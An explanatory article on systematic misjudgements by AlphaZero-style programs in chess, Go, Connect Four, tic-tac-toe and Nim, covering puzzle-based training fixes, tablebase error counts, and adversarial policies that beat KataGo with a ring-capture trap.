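In the best known of Penrose's positions, White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns at the edge of the board, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White's king can keep moving on light squares, where the bishops can never attack it, so the game ends in a draw under the fifty-move rule.

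White has seven legal moves. Four move the king to a light square and keep the draw. The other three lose because they break the wall. One pushes a pawn, and two capture a rook with a pawn.

ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* discusses a drawn position in which Black has three bishops. A person can see the draw without calculating, but a program that relies on search has to search up to 100 turns ahead, until the fifty-move rule ends the game. The article reports a computer evaluation of 24.91 pawns in Black's favour, and explains that programs will keep showing a large advantage until the fifty-move limit approaches. Removing one bishop didn't help. When the writer removed two, an old program, Fritz 13, found the draw within seconds, because Black had far fewer possible moves and the program could search much further ahead.

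A fortress poses a similar problem, and can arise in ordinary games. In 1970 Laszlo Hazai was losing to Arshak Petrosian and offered his queen for a knight, which Petrosian accepted. Hazai then locked the remaining pawns so that Petrosian's queen had no way in, and the players agreed a draw. McShane (2025) notes in *Man and machine* that Petrosian could have won by delaying the capture. The capture therefore turned a winning position into a draw, even though it gained Petrosian a queen.

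Zahavy and colleagues made two test sets from this kind of material:

- The Penrose set has 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them, and fortresses. The program has to judge the result. On the scale from -1 to +1, its value after searching has to be within 0.5 of the right answer.
- The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of them several moves long. The program has to find every move of the solution. In one, White has five bishops, all on dark squares, and has to force mate.

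A program can misjudge a position and still play it well. In the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, Dann Corbit guesses that every strong chess program will misjudge Penrose's position but draw it in actual play. A program that scores low on the Penrose set therefore judges those positions poorly, but it may still avoid losing them.

### What AlphaZero made of them

For Penrose's best-known position, Zahavy and colleagues compared AlphaZero's prior, the network's value before any search, and the value after a search.

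| | Ordinary AlphaZero | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | about equal for all legal moves | only the four king moves |
| Value before search | win for White | draw after a king move, loss otherwise |
| Value after search | loss for White | draw after a king move, loss otherwise |

The prior did not help the search choose a move. The network's value wrongly showed White winning, which is strange because White has almost no pieces. The search corrected this but rated White's chances too low.

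In Penrose's other position, White has two legal moves and both draw. AlphaZero's network again predicted a win for White, but this time the search corrected the value to a draw.

The network can also misjudge positions where the choice of move matters a great deal. One Challenge puzzle reaches a position where Black is about to promote a pawn in the corner. White can draw only by moving the king to one particular square, after which a bishop can shut the new queen in. AlphaZero's network gave that move a low prior, rated every legal move as a win for White, and chose a wrong one.

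### Letting it practise on the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues then started half of AlphaZero's training games from the normal opening position and half from a randomly chosen puzzle. They didn't give AlphaZero the solutions, so it had to find them by playing both sides. They also tried three more changes, adding each to the ones before. All versions used a million simulations (visits) per position when tested.

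| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Some games start partway through a solution | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random moves early in the game | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Some games start closer to the fifty-move limit | 94.11% | 100% |

The first two versions use the same type of network and the same search, so the difference comes from the positions they practised on. AlphaZero can learn to handle these positions, but it doesn't learn this from ordinary games. This comparison can't show whether it learned anything general, because it practised on the positions it was tested on.

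The other changes help the program explore. A long puzzle may have only one right move at each step, so a program that starts at the beginning and goes wrong early never reaches the later steps. Starting some games partway through, and choosing moves more randomly for the first 15 turns, gives it more chances to find the rest of the solution.

The last change helps with locked positions. One of the network's inputs counts turns towards the fifty-move limit, which comes at 100 because both sides' turns are counted. Zahavy and colleagues started some games with the count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80. From 80, a locked position becomes a draw after 20 more turns, so the network can more easily learn that neither side is making progress.

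Two further experiments tested whether the practice carried over to new positions. In the first, AlphaZero practised on 36 positions chosen at random from the Penrose set and was tested on the other 17. It judged 15 of the 17 correctly (88.24%). Most of the 17 were probably very similar to positions it had practised on, with a piece added or a pawn moved.

In the second experiment, Zahavy and colleagues held back Penrose's best-known position and its 16 variations. AlphaZero practised on the rest of the set, including the other Penrose position and the fortresses, but judged only 2 of the 17 held-back positions correctly (11.76%). It didn't apply what it had learned about one locked position to another, although a person would probably see that the same idea applies to both.

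The 88.24% looks less impressive because a program that always answered "draw" would score about 87%. By the solutions that Zahavy and colleagues list, 46 of the 53 positions are draws. AlphaZero can't have learned simply to answer "draw" every time, because it would then have got 15 of the 17 positions right in the second experiment too. But it may have learned that positions resembling one of the families it practised on are usually draws. It could then score well in the first experiment without having learned why one extra piece can turn a draw into a win.

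After practising on all 53 positions, AlphaZero judged 51 of them correctly (96.23%). Seven of the positions aren't draws, and it must have judged at least five of those correctly, so it had learned to do more than call every position a draw.

### How bad is ordinary AlphaZero?

The scores of 11.76% and 3.64% probably understate AlphaZero's ability. For these experiments, Zahavy and colleagues used a quick form of training that adjusts the network on a quarter of the usual number of positions at a time, which they say produces a significantly weaker program.

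Zahavy and colleagues also trained AlphaZero fully, and it then did as well against Stockfish 8 as the published version. With the same million simulations, the fully trained program solved 28.89% of the Challenge set and 40.88% of the Penrose set. The Challenge set result can be compared only approximately with those from the practice experiments, because the percentages in those experiments fit a set of 17 puzzles, not 15. The practice experiments used only the quick training, so it is unknown how much the fully trained program would gain from practising on the puzzles.

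Zahavy and colleagues then let the fully trained program run 100 million simulations per position, and compared it with Stockfish and with Crystal, a version of Stockfish adapted to solve puzzles and recognise fortresses. They gave those programs 20 minutes per move, which they considered equivalent. For comparison, they used two larger puzzle collections, one of 200 positions that computer chess enthusiasts on the TalkChess forum found hard for programs, and one of 560 difficult puzzles from games on Lichess.

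| Program | Challenge | Penrose | TalkChess | Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 30.0% | 45.3% | 66.0% | 93.7% |
| Stockfish 8 | 46.7% | 32.2% | 73.9% | 99.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 51.3% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 99.9% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 53.3% | 58.5% | 87.6% | 99.9% |

AlphaZero did well on the Lichess puzzles, which are hard but come from real games. Increasing the search from one million to 100 million simulations raised its score on the TalkChess set from 32% to 66%, but added only about one percentage point on the Challenge set and about four on the Penrose set. This suggests that the Challenge and Penrose sets are difficult for AlphaZero mainly because their positions are unlike those in its own games, and that searching longer helps little.

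The positions in both sets were chosen because programs failed on them, so these percentages don't measure how often AlphaZero misjudges unusual positions in general. Stockfish also failed on many of them, so the difficulty isn't limited to programs that learn by self-play.

### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to improve AlphaZero without showing it any puzzles. They trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that identifies the player. Nine received a small reward for games in which their pieces stood on different squares from those of the most similar other player. The tenth, player 0, was rewarded only for results. Together, the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

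A position that is strange to one player may be less strange to another. With full training and 100 million simulations, a group of players solved 53.3% of the Challenge set and 54.7% of the Penrose set, counting a position as solved if any player in the group solved it. AlphaZero solved 30.0% and 45.3%. Some players solved the original Penrose positions without practising on them.

Those figures assume that someone who knows the answer can pick the player who found it. Otherwise, the program has to choose a player based on their search results, for example one whose search gives high confidence in its move. With players chosen this way, the team solved 42.2% of the Challenge set and 49.7% of the Penrose set. Player 0 alone did about as well on both, so the benefit on these sets came from training as part of a team, not from choosing among the players. On the TalkChess positions, choosing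 among them raised the score from player 0's 68.4% to 77.6%.

Because ten players get ten attempts, Zahavy and colleagues also compared the team with repeated searches by player 0 on the Lichess puzzles, and the team solved more. In ordinary chess, choosing a suitable player for each opening made the team about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero.

The gains are not consistent, however. With full training but only a million simulations, the team solved 17.8% of the Challenge set when it had to choose a player, while AlphaZero solved 28.9%. The set has 15 puzzles, so the difference is less than two puzzles.

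### Do these failures contradict Silver?

Silver's 100 positions and DeepMind's chess puzzles test different things. If the 100 positions came from AlphaGo's games, similar ones would have come up often in AlphaZero's self-play, and it could have corrected its errors. Three bishops facing a lone king across a wall of pawns would almost never have come up. The puzzle experiments support Silver's explanation, because AlphaZero corrected most of its errors once its training games started from the positions it misjudged.

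Self-play can only be relied on to remove misjudgements from positions that the program keeps reaching, or from others similar enough for the network to generalise. On Reddit, Silver wrote of "finally erasing these issues from AlphaGo", which could suggest that enough self-play removes misjudgements everywhere. The Go program KataGo contradicts that broader reading, because players have found groups of stones arranged in a ring that it misjudges.

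Silver also told Communications of the ACM that when the team restarted training from new random numbers, the program fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order. But separately trained copies of AlphaZero share only some of their remaining errors. Zahavy and colleagues trained three copies that differed only in their random starting point, and together these solved more puzzles than one copy did alone.

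### Programs since then

Lc0 now handles fortresses well in at least some games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Lc0, using a large transformer network, built a fortress against Stockfish and drew. Stockfish evaluated its own position as 7 pawns ahead after examining 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves. An evaluation of 3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

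McShane reports a similar game from April 2025. Stockfish evaluated the position as practically won when Lc0 gave up its queen and sealed off its side of the board. Stockfish spent dozens of moves failing to break through, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match. Because the two games were picked for their fortresses, they can't show how often Lc0 judges such positions correctly.

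Earlier tests of Lc0 gave less encouraging results. Zahavy and colleagues report that the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several of its networks in 2021 on fortresses that he had altered by adding or removing pieces. Given a million simulations, the best network still failed to solve some of them. Sometimes the search had hardly explored the right move, and sometimes Lc0 played the right move but still misjudged the position.

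Composed puzzles with a long forced solution may favour Stockfish instead. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 and Lc0 on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous study that is also in the Challenge set, and Stockfish did better. It concludes that a broad and efficient search may still be the most robust approach. Unlike a fortress, where a search has little to find, this kind of puzzle has a winning line that a wide search can discover even if the first moves look bad.

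Stockfish's developers say that it has since improved at fortresses too. They announced in January 2026 that version 18 evaluates them "significantly better than previous versions", but gave no figures. They trained Stockfish's network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had evaluated, so Stockfish may have picked up some of Leela's judgement, including its errors. Nobody seems to have published scores on the Penrose set for version 18 or for version 19, which followed in September.

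New test positions are also becoming easier to make. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to generate chess positions, some of which Stockfish needs a long search to solve. Positions generated after a program's training could show whether it has learned to judge strange positions in general or is only familiar with the famous ones.

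## What do solved games show about its errors?

Nobody knows the result of most chess and Go positions under perfect play, so most evidence about AlphaZero's misjudgements comes from composed puzzles and other programs' evaluations. In a solved game, a computer can look up that result for any position. Researchers can therefore test a program on millions of positions that were not chosen for their difficulty, and count its errors exactly.

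A mistake is a move that lowers the game-theoretic value. No move can do this in a lost position, so a count of mistakes leaves those positions out. Researchers can also compare the network's value estimate with the true result, which works in every position.

### Perfect results from a faulty network

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, with 25 visits per move. The program soon drew reliably against a perfect opponent, the best possible result. The researchers then compared the network's value with the true result in every legal position.

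The study measured each error as the square of the difference between the network's evaluation and the position's true value, so it lies between 0 and 4. In a drawn position the error can't exceed 1, so an error above 1 means the network expected the wrong side to win. There was a cluster of such errors, and another above 3.5, where the network was almost certain of the wrong winner. By the study's figures, about 4% of all positions had an error above 3.

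The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen and colleagues reported an average generalisation error of 1.44. A network that output 0 for every position would never have an error above 1, so this network's forecasts for unfamiliar positions were, on average, less accurate than a constant forecast of 0.

The program still got perfect results, partly because good play kept it away from many of those positions and partly because the search corrected the network. In his dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) replayed the games with the search switched off, and the results became much worse. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, because the program picked moves at random in proportion to the probabilities the policy gave them. It would sometimes have played a bad move even if the policy's most probable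 move was always right.

Grupen and colleagues also trained a version whose games started from random positions, and it made no errors above 3. The network was therefore large enough to hold roughly correct values for the whole game, but ordinary self-play hadn't produced them. DeepMind's experiments with Penrose's positions gave a similar result for chess.

Connect Four is a much bigger game, in which two players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and try to line up four. Grupen and colleagues looked for errors in it instead of checking every position. They had a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move that its search ranked lowest, and kept the positions near the end of the game where the value had an error above 1. They found 52,768, with an average error of 2.36. Such positions are therefore easy to find, but this method doesn't show what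 share of all positions they make up.

### When the policy and the value contradict each other

In some tic-tac-toe positions, AlphaZero's policy picked a winning move while its value predicted a loss. Training allows this because the loss function has separate terms for the policy and the value, and neither penalises a contradiction between them. Grupen and colleagues call such contradictions policy-value misalignment.

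To measure it, they compare two ways of choosing a move. The first, π_p, is the share of visits that each move gets in the search. The second, π_v, uses only the network's values for the positions one move ahead:

π_v(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

Here v(a) is the value of the position after move a, seen from the side choosing the move, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. The misalignment is

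Σ π_p(a) · log(π_p(a) / π_v(a))

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the search gives 80% of its visits to the first and 10% to each of the others. If the values after the moves are 0.9, -0.5 and -0.5, then π_v is about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the misalignment is 0.04. If the values are -0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the first move has the lowest value, and the misalignment is 1.29.

The measure also counts harmless differences, so a high score doesn't always mean that the program contradicts itself. In a Connect Four position where all seven moves win, the correct values are all +1 and π_v gives each move one seventh. If a program always plays the same one of these moves, its misalignment is log 7, or 1.95, even though it plays a winning move and its values correctly rate that move as a win.

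Grupen and colleagues changed the training in two ways to reduce both problems. On some turns in the training games, the program picks its move from π_v, which leads it into positions it values too highly. For each position, it also stores the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value differs most from the original's. They tested the changes on the difficult positions from Connect Four and 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe.

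| | Ordinary AlphaZero | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 tic-tac-toe, average error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4 by 4 tic-tac-toe, misalignment | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four, average error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, misalignment | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The comparison is biased toward the new method because it uses positions that ordinary AlphaZero got wrong. The figures for ordinary tic-tac-toe are fairer because they cover every position. In that game, the share of errors above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%. Grupen also found that the new policy played better than the old one when neither used search, though still not perfectly.

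### Leela in chess endings

Chess endings can be used to test a full-size network. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Lc0 with tablebases in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They tested every position in which a mistake was possible, about 20.7 million. Haque's 2021 thesis of the same title also tested a 1% sample of a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen.

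The table gives the number of mistakes per million positions:

| Visits per move | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 2,306 | 18,573 |
| 400 | 35 | 857 |
| 800 | 12 | 516 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 278 |

Lc0 played the four-piece endings almost perfectly. Even without search, its policy chose a correct move in 99.8% of positions, many of which would not arise in sensible play. An early network from the same training run was wrong about 10% of the time without search and 0.8% of the time with a search of 400 visits.

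The mistakes are far more common with five pieces, but Haque picked that ending partly because it contains positions that people find difficult. A single ending isn't enough to show how quickly the error rate grows as pieces are added.

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by the number of turns to checkmate (for drawn positions, they used the slowest mate that a wrong move would allow). Without search, Lc0 made most mistakes at distances from mate that few positions have, whether short or long. This fits the idea that the network is worst at the positions that were rarest in its training, but they counted positions in the tablebase, not in Lc0's training games. With a search of 400 visits, all the remaining mistakes were in positions far from mate.

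Lc0's network can find a winning move even when mate is distant. In the longest win of the five-piece ending, which takes 131 turns counting both sides, it picked a winning first move without any search.

Search occasionally replaced the policy's correct move with a mistake. In one position, each side has a king and a single pawn on its starting square. White wins by pushing the pawn two squares. Both pawns become queens, and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. Lc0's policy narrowly preferred the winning push to a king move that only draws. But the network valued the position after the push at 0.11 and the position after the king move at 0.15, so the search played the king move. It switched to the push only after about 2,700 visits, once it had reached positions where Black was losing the queen, which the network valued above 0.99.

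The priors count for less as a search gets longer, so wrong values can lead the search away from a good move. In one five-piece position, Lc0 chose the right move for the first 36 visits, then a wrong one until visit 80,187. In a match, AlphaZero examined that many positions in less than two seconds. But in training, where each move got 800 visits, AlphaZero would have played the wrong move, and the next network would have learned it.

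Some errors persist even in much longer searches. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a game against Stockfish 12 in which Lc0 missed a forced mate in five moves. Lc0 still hadn't found the mate when they let it examine more than a million positions. The first move of the mate had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, so the search probably went wrong at a later move.

Stockfish's network also makes mistakes when it plays without search. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested both programs on endings with up to five pieces. Lc0's policy made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish's network. In the four endings where they added a search of 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes.

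### Lost positions that the program wins

The tablebase studies test one move at a time, but in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) followed whole games of Connect Four and checked every move against a perfect solver. In 60 games against itself, ordinary AlphaZero chose one of the solver's best moves on 1,700 of 2,165 turns, or 78.5%. In positions reached by random moves, it chose a best move in 33 of 56, or 58.9%. It never played a perfect game, and its first mistake usually came on the first or second turn.

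The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that still wins, but more slowly than the best one, counts as a mismatch. This ranking also gives lost positions a best move, so the count includes them. The drop in random positions fits the pattern in tic-tac-toe, but there are only 56 of these positions, so the 58.9% could easily be off by 13 percentage points either way. They may also be harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

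Kong and colleagues then checked what happened after a player reached a lost position. In 814 of the 2,165 positions, the side to move would lose against perfect play. In 117 of these, or 14.4%, the same side went on to win because its opponent failed to take advantage.

When a player wins a training game from a lost position, the final result gives the network the wrong labels: +1 for the lost position and -1 for the opponent's winning positions from the same part of the game.

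An occasional wrong label does limited damage, because the average result still shows that the position is bad. A mistake that the program makes every time is worse, because every game from that position then gets the wrong label, and nothing in the training data shows that the opponent had a win.

The 117 cases come from games played after training, so they show that the problem occurs but not how much it contributed to the program's errors. Kong and colleagues added a training loss term that rewards the policy for matching the solver's best moves. The program then matched the solver on 84.9% of turns in its own games and in 43 of the 56 random positions, and its first mistake came about four turns later than before. But the share of lost positions that it later won rose slightly, to 17.4%. The moves improved even though misleading results didn't become rarer, so wrong labels can't fully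 explain the errors.

### A rule that self-play fails to learn

Wrong labels should do more harm when positions that look alike have opposite values, because the labels of similar positions then can't help the network correct a wrong one. Nim is an extreme case. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Mathematicians have known the winning rule since 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the side to move is lost. Otherwise it can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 4 and 6 counters, the columns look like this:

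| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two counts are odd. Taking one counter from the heap of 6 leaves 5, which is 101 in binary, and makes all three counts even. The other ten legal moves lose.

Neural networks have trouble learning parity, such as whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so someone who sees all but one of the digits still can't tell what it is. But someone who sees most of a chess or Go board can usually make a good guess about who is ahead.

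Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps held 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth held 11 and the seventh held 13. The program made 50 to 100 search visits per move. With five heaps, it improved quickly and its policy chose far more winning moves than random guessing would. With seven, it stopped improving and its policy was hardly better than random.

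They also report that the value predicted the right winner in 90% of positions with five heaps, over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven. A network that always predicted a win for the side to move would also score 90% with five heaps, because 3,456 of the 3,840 possible positions are wins. With seven heaps about 94% of positions are wins, so that network would have done much better than theirs unless the 10,000 positions they sampled were balanced between wins and losses. The policy results are therefore better evidence of what the program had learned.

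Zhou and Riis use these results to distinguish two kinds of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an expert plays correctly from every position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of 2, because every later move removes one heap and neither player can change the result. A program can become a champion by memorising that first move. To be an expert, it would need to know whether the number of heaps of 1 is odd or even whenever the heap of 2 remains.

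Parity matters in some chess endings too, especially when the side to move would rather pass. Zhou and Riis composed a pawn ending that works like a small game of Nim. Lc0's policy gave a losing pawn move a prior of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But its value estimates for the two moves were right, and the search found the winning move within a few visits.

The journal *Machine Learning* published the Nim paper in March 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's announcement, *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) described games like Nim as a way to find an AI system's blind spots before people rely on it. In the university's longer statement, Riis said that strong performance "is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

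Adding the previous position to a network's input can make Nim easier to learn. On a demonstration page, *NIM*, a network given only the current position stays close to chance, but one given both positions can learn how to answer the last move. Kong and colleagues tried a similar change in another game, Chomp, and it didn't help.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Ordinary AlphaZero found this method on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards.

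No such trick works on a 10 by 11 board, where the program made a mistake on the first move of all 60 games. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's moves to the training, the program played all 60 games perfectly. It had become what Zhou and Riis call a champion but not an expert, because it still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 winning positions reached by random moves.

### How far do these results apply to AlphaZero?

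The error rates themselves don't carry over to chess and Go. Kong and colleagues trained their Connect Four program on about 14,000 games, whereas AlphaZero's chess run used 44 million, so their program's bad opening moves may reflect too little training. Grupen and colleagues trained theirs on 7.5 million games and report that it learned to play optimally, with only 50 visits per move. Nim is also a poor guide to chess and Go, where a network can usually learn something useful from part of the board. Queen Mary University of London itself cautions that the Nim results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in those games.

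A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly and still predict the wrong winner with high confidence in 4% of positions, so good match results don't prove that AlphaZero's values are right everywhere. Chess has far more positions than any program could visit in training, so AlphaZero depends much more on generalising. Its network is also much larger, which may help it generalise better, and Lc0's 99.8% in four-piece endings suggests that it does.

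That figure describes Lc0's moves, but the errors in tic-tac-toe were in the values. Haque and colleagues list a closer check of Lc0's values as future work. Such a check could include lost positions, which a count of bad moves cannot, and it would show whether a full-size network is ever as confidently wrong as the small ones.

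## Can an opponent steer these programs into positions they misjudge?

Misjudging a position doesn't affect a program's results if the position never comes up, but an opponent who knew about such positions might be able to bring them about. In 2017 Thomas Anthony, who was developing a training method very similar to AlphaGo Zero's, gave a reason to think that search prevents this. Answering a question in Silver's Reddit session about why AlphaGo Zero's training was so stable, he wrote that an opponent who tries to leave familiar positions will usually have to play "moves that the MCTS has worked out strong responses to". The program would then have "an unassailable lead" by the time the game became unfamiliar.

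Anthony also thought that search would remove weaknesses during training. The search has to examine a position where the opponent plays badly before the network can learn to aim for it, and by then the search would already have found better replies.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues in effect tested these ideas in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo.

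### Training an opponent for KataGo

The adversary learns much as AlphaZero does, with three differences:

- The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own turns.
- When the adversary's search comes to one of KataGo's turns, it uses KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker therefore has to be able to run that network, but doesn't need access to the numbers inside it.
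- KataGo gets stronger as the adversary improves. Training begins against an early KataGo network without search and ends against the strongest one at the time, with 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited a scoring rule. KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which end the game when both players pass and count every stone still on the board as alive. Human players would agree that a few stray stones inside enemy territory are dead and would remove them. The adversary took one corner and left stray stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had won, and the adversary passed too. KataGo then got no points for the areas that contained stray stones. On average, it had predicted a win by about 135 points and lost by about 86.

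The adversary won 99.9% of these games, but they are weak evidence of how well KataGo plays Go. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that KataGo would have won under realistic scoring. The trick also stopped working once KataGo used 32 search visits per move.

Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This one wins by capturing a large group of stones, so its wins don't depend on the scoring rule. It also beats KataGo without the patch:

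| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. The team estimates that KataGo is stronger than any human with about 128 or more visits per move, and that 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

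The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it as both Black and White. The team also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search was designed for opponents that reply like KataGo, so it may have lost some games to humans for that reason, though the team doubts this made much difference. Since KataGo beats professionals and beginners beat the adversary, the adversary must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than through general skill.

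People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS, a version of KataGo run independently of the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

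### How the trap works

The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker makes a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

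In one game that the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary made the small group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Surrounding it took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves and won by a huge margin. The analysis suggests that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found those moves.

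For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate also fell late in its loss to Lee Sedol, but KataGo's error lasts much longer.

KataGo's reward for points does not help, because defending a ring it evaluates as safe appears to gain no points. An early and much weaker KataGo network lost less often to later versions of the adversary. The team's expert thinks this was because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the ring.

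By the time KataGo's estimate falls, it is usually too late to save the ring. In the game above, KataGo played on for another 109 moves, but a human in its place would have had no chance either, because the ring was so large that losing it outweighed KataGo's lead on the rest of the board. These games are therefore evidence that KataGo misjudges certain positions, not that it defends lost ones badly.

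### Why searching longer doesn't solve it

Search could reveal the capture, but the network's outputs direct few visits toward it. Suppose the attacker needs four more moves to capture the ring, and each move gets 5% of the visits to the position where it is played. Only one visit in 160,000 then follows the whole sequence. A search of 4,096 visits will probably never reach the capture, and one of 10 million will reach it about 60 times. A real search gives more visits to moves that score well, but the attacker's moves may not score well until the capture is close.

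Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 50,000 visits it preferred a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 visits it did so in eight.

Those positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against searches of at most 256 visits. The final version had trained against much longer searches, and its traps were harder to see. KataGo's last chance to escape came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and let it search each one for a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

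The adversary's win rate understates how often KataGo misjudges the danger. The team examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in each one KataGo had built a ring or something close to it. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but often with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game.

Anthony was right that leaving familiar positions puts a player at a disadvantage, since the adversary falls far behind within ten moves. But KataGo can still lose that lead, because its search relies on a network that misjudges the ring. Contrary to his second argument, self-play may also fail to expose the error, because neither side has much reason to attack a ring that their shared network evaluates as safe. His explanation of why training is stable could still be correct, because stable training can leave an error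 like this in place.

### Why rings?

Wu, KataGo's author, thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information from the far side of the board has to pass through many layers.

A simple way for a network to count the liberties of a chain of stones would be to pass a running total along the chain. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west. This works unless the chain forms a ring, where the total returns to its starting point and the network adds the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties could then appear to have six or nine, and seem too safe to need defending.

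To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. This is harder to learn, and training would rarely reward it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and the simple method works in the rest. Small rings around a single empty point are very common, and he expects the network to handle them without trouble.

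The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from editing the positions. When someone changes a few stones so that the ring no longer closes, KataGo usually stops misjudging the position, even if the small group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and later training on rings changed the same parts. These tests show that the ring matters, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

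Other Go programs make the same error. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. These rates are low, but a player who loses to beginners should never beat either program. The adversary won these games even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Wu tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open program built on AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged the rings. People have also beaten SAI and FineArt, a Chinese program, by playing the attack themselves.

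*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also describes a similar experiment on a close copy of AlphaZero. A team that included two of AlphaZero's authors trained an attacker that won 90% of its games against the copy playing without search, and 65% against the copy using 800 visits per move. With 800 visits, the copy's strength was somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human player. It is unclear whether the attack involved rings.

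### Harmless stones that cause blunders

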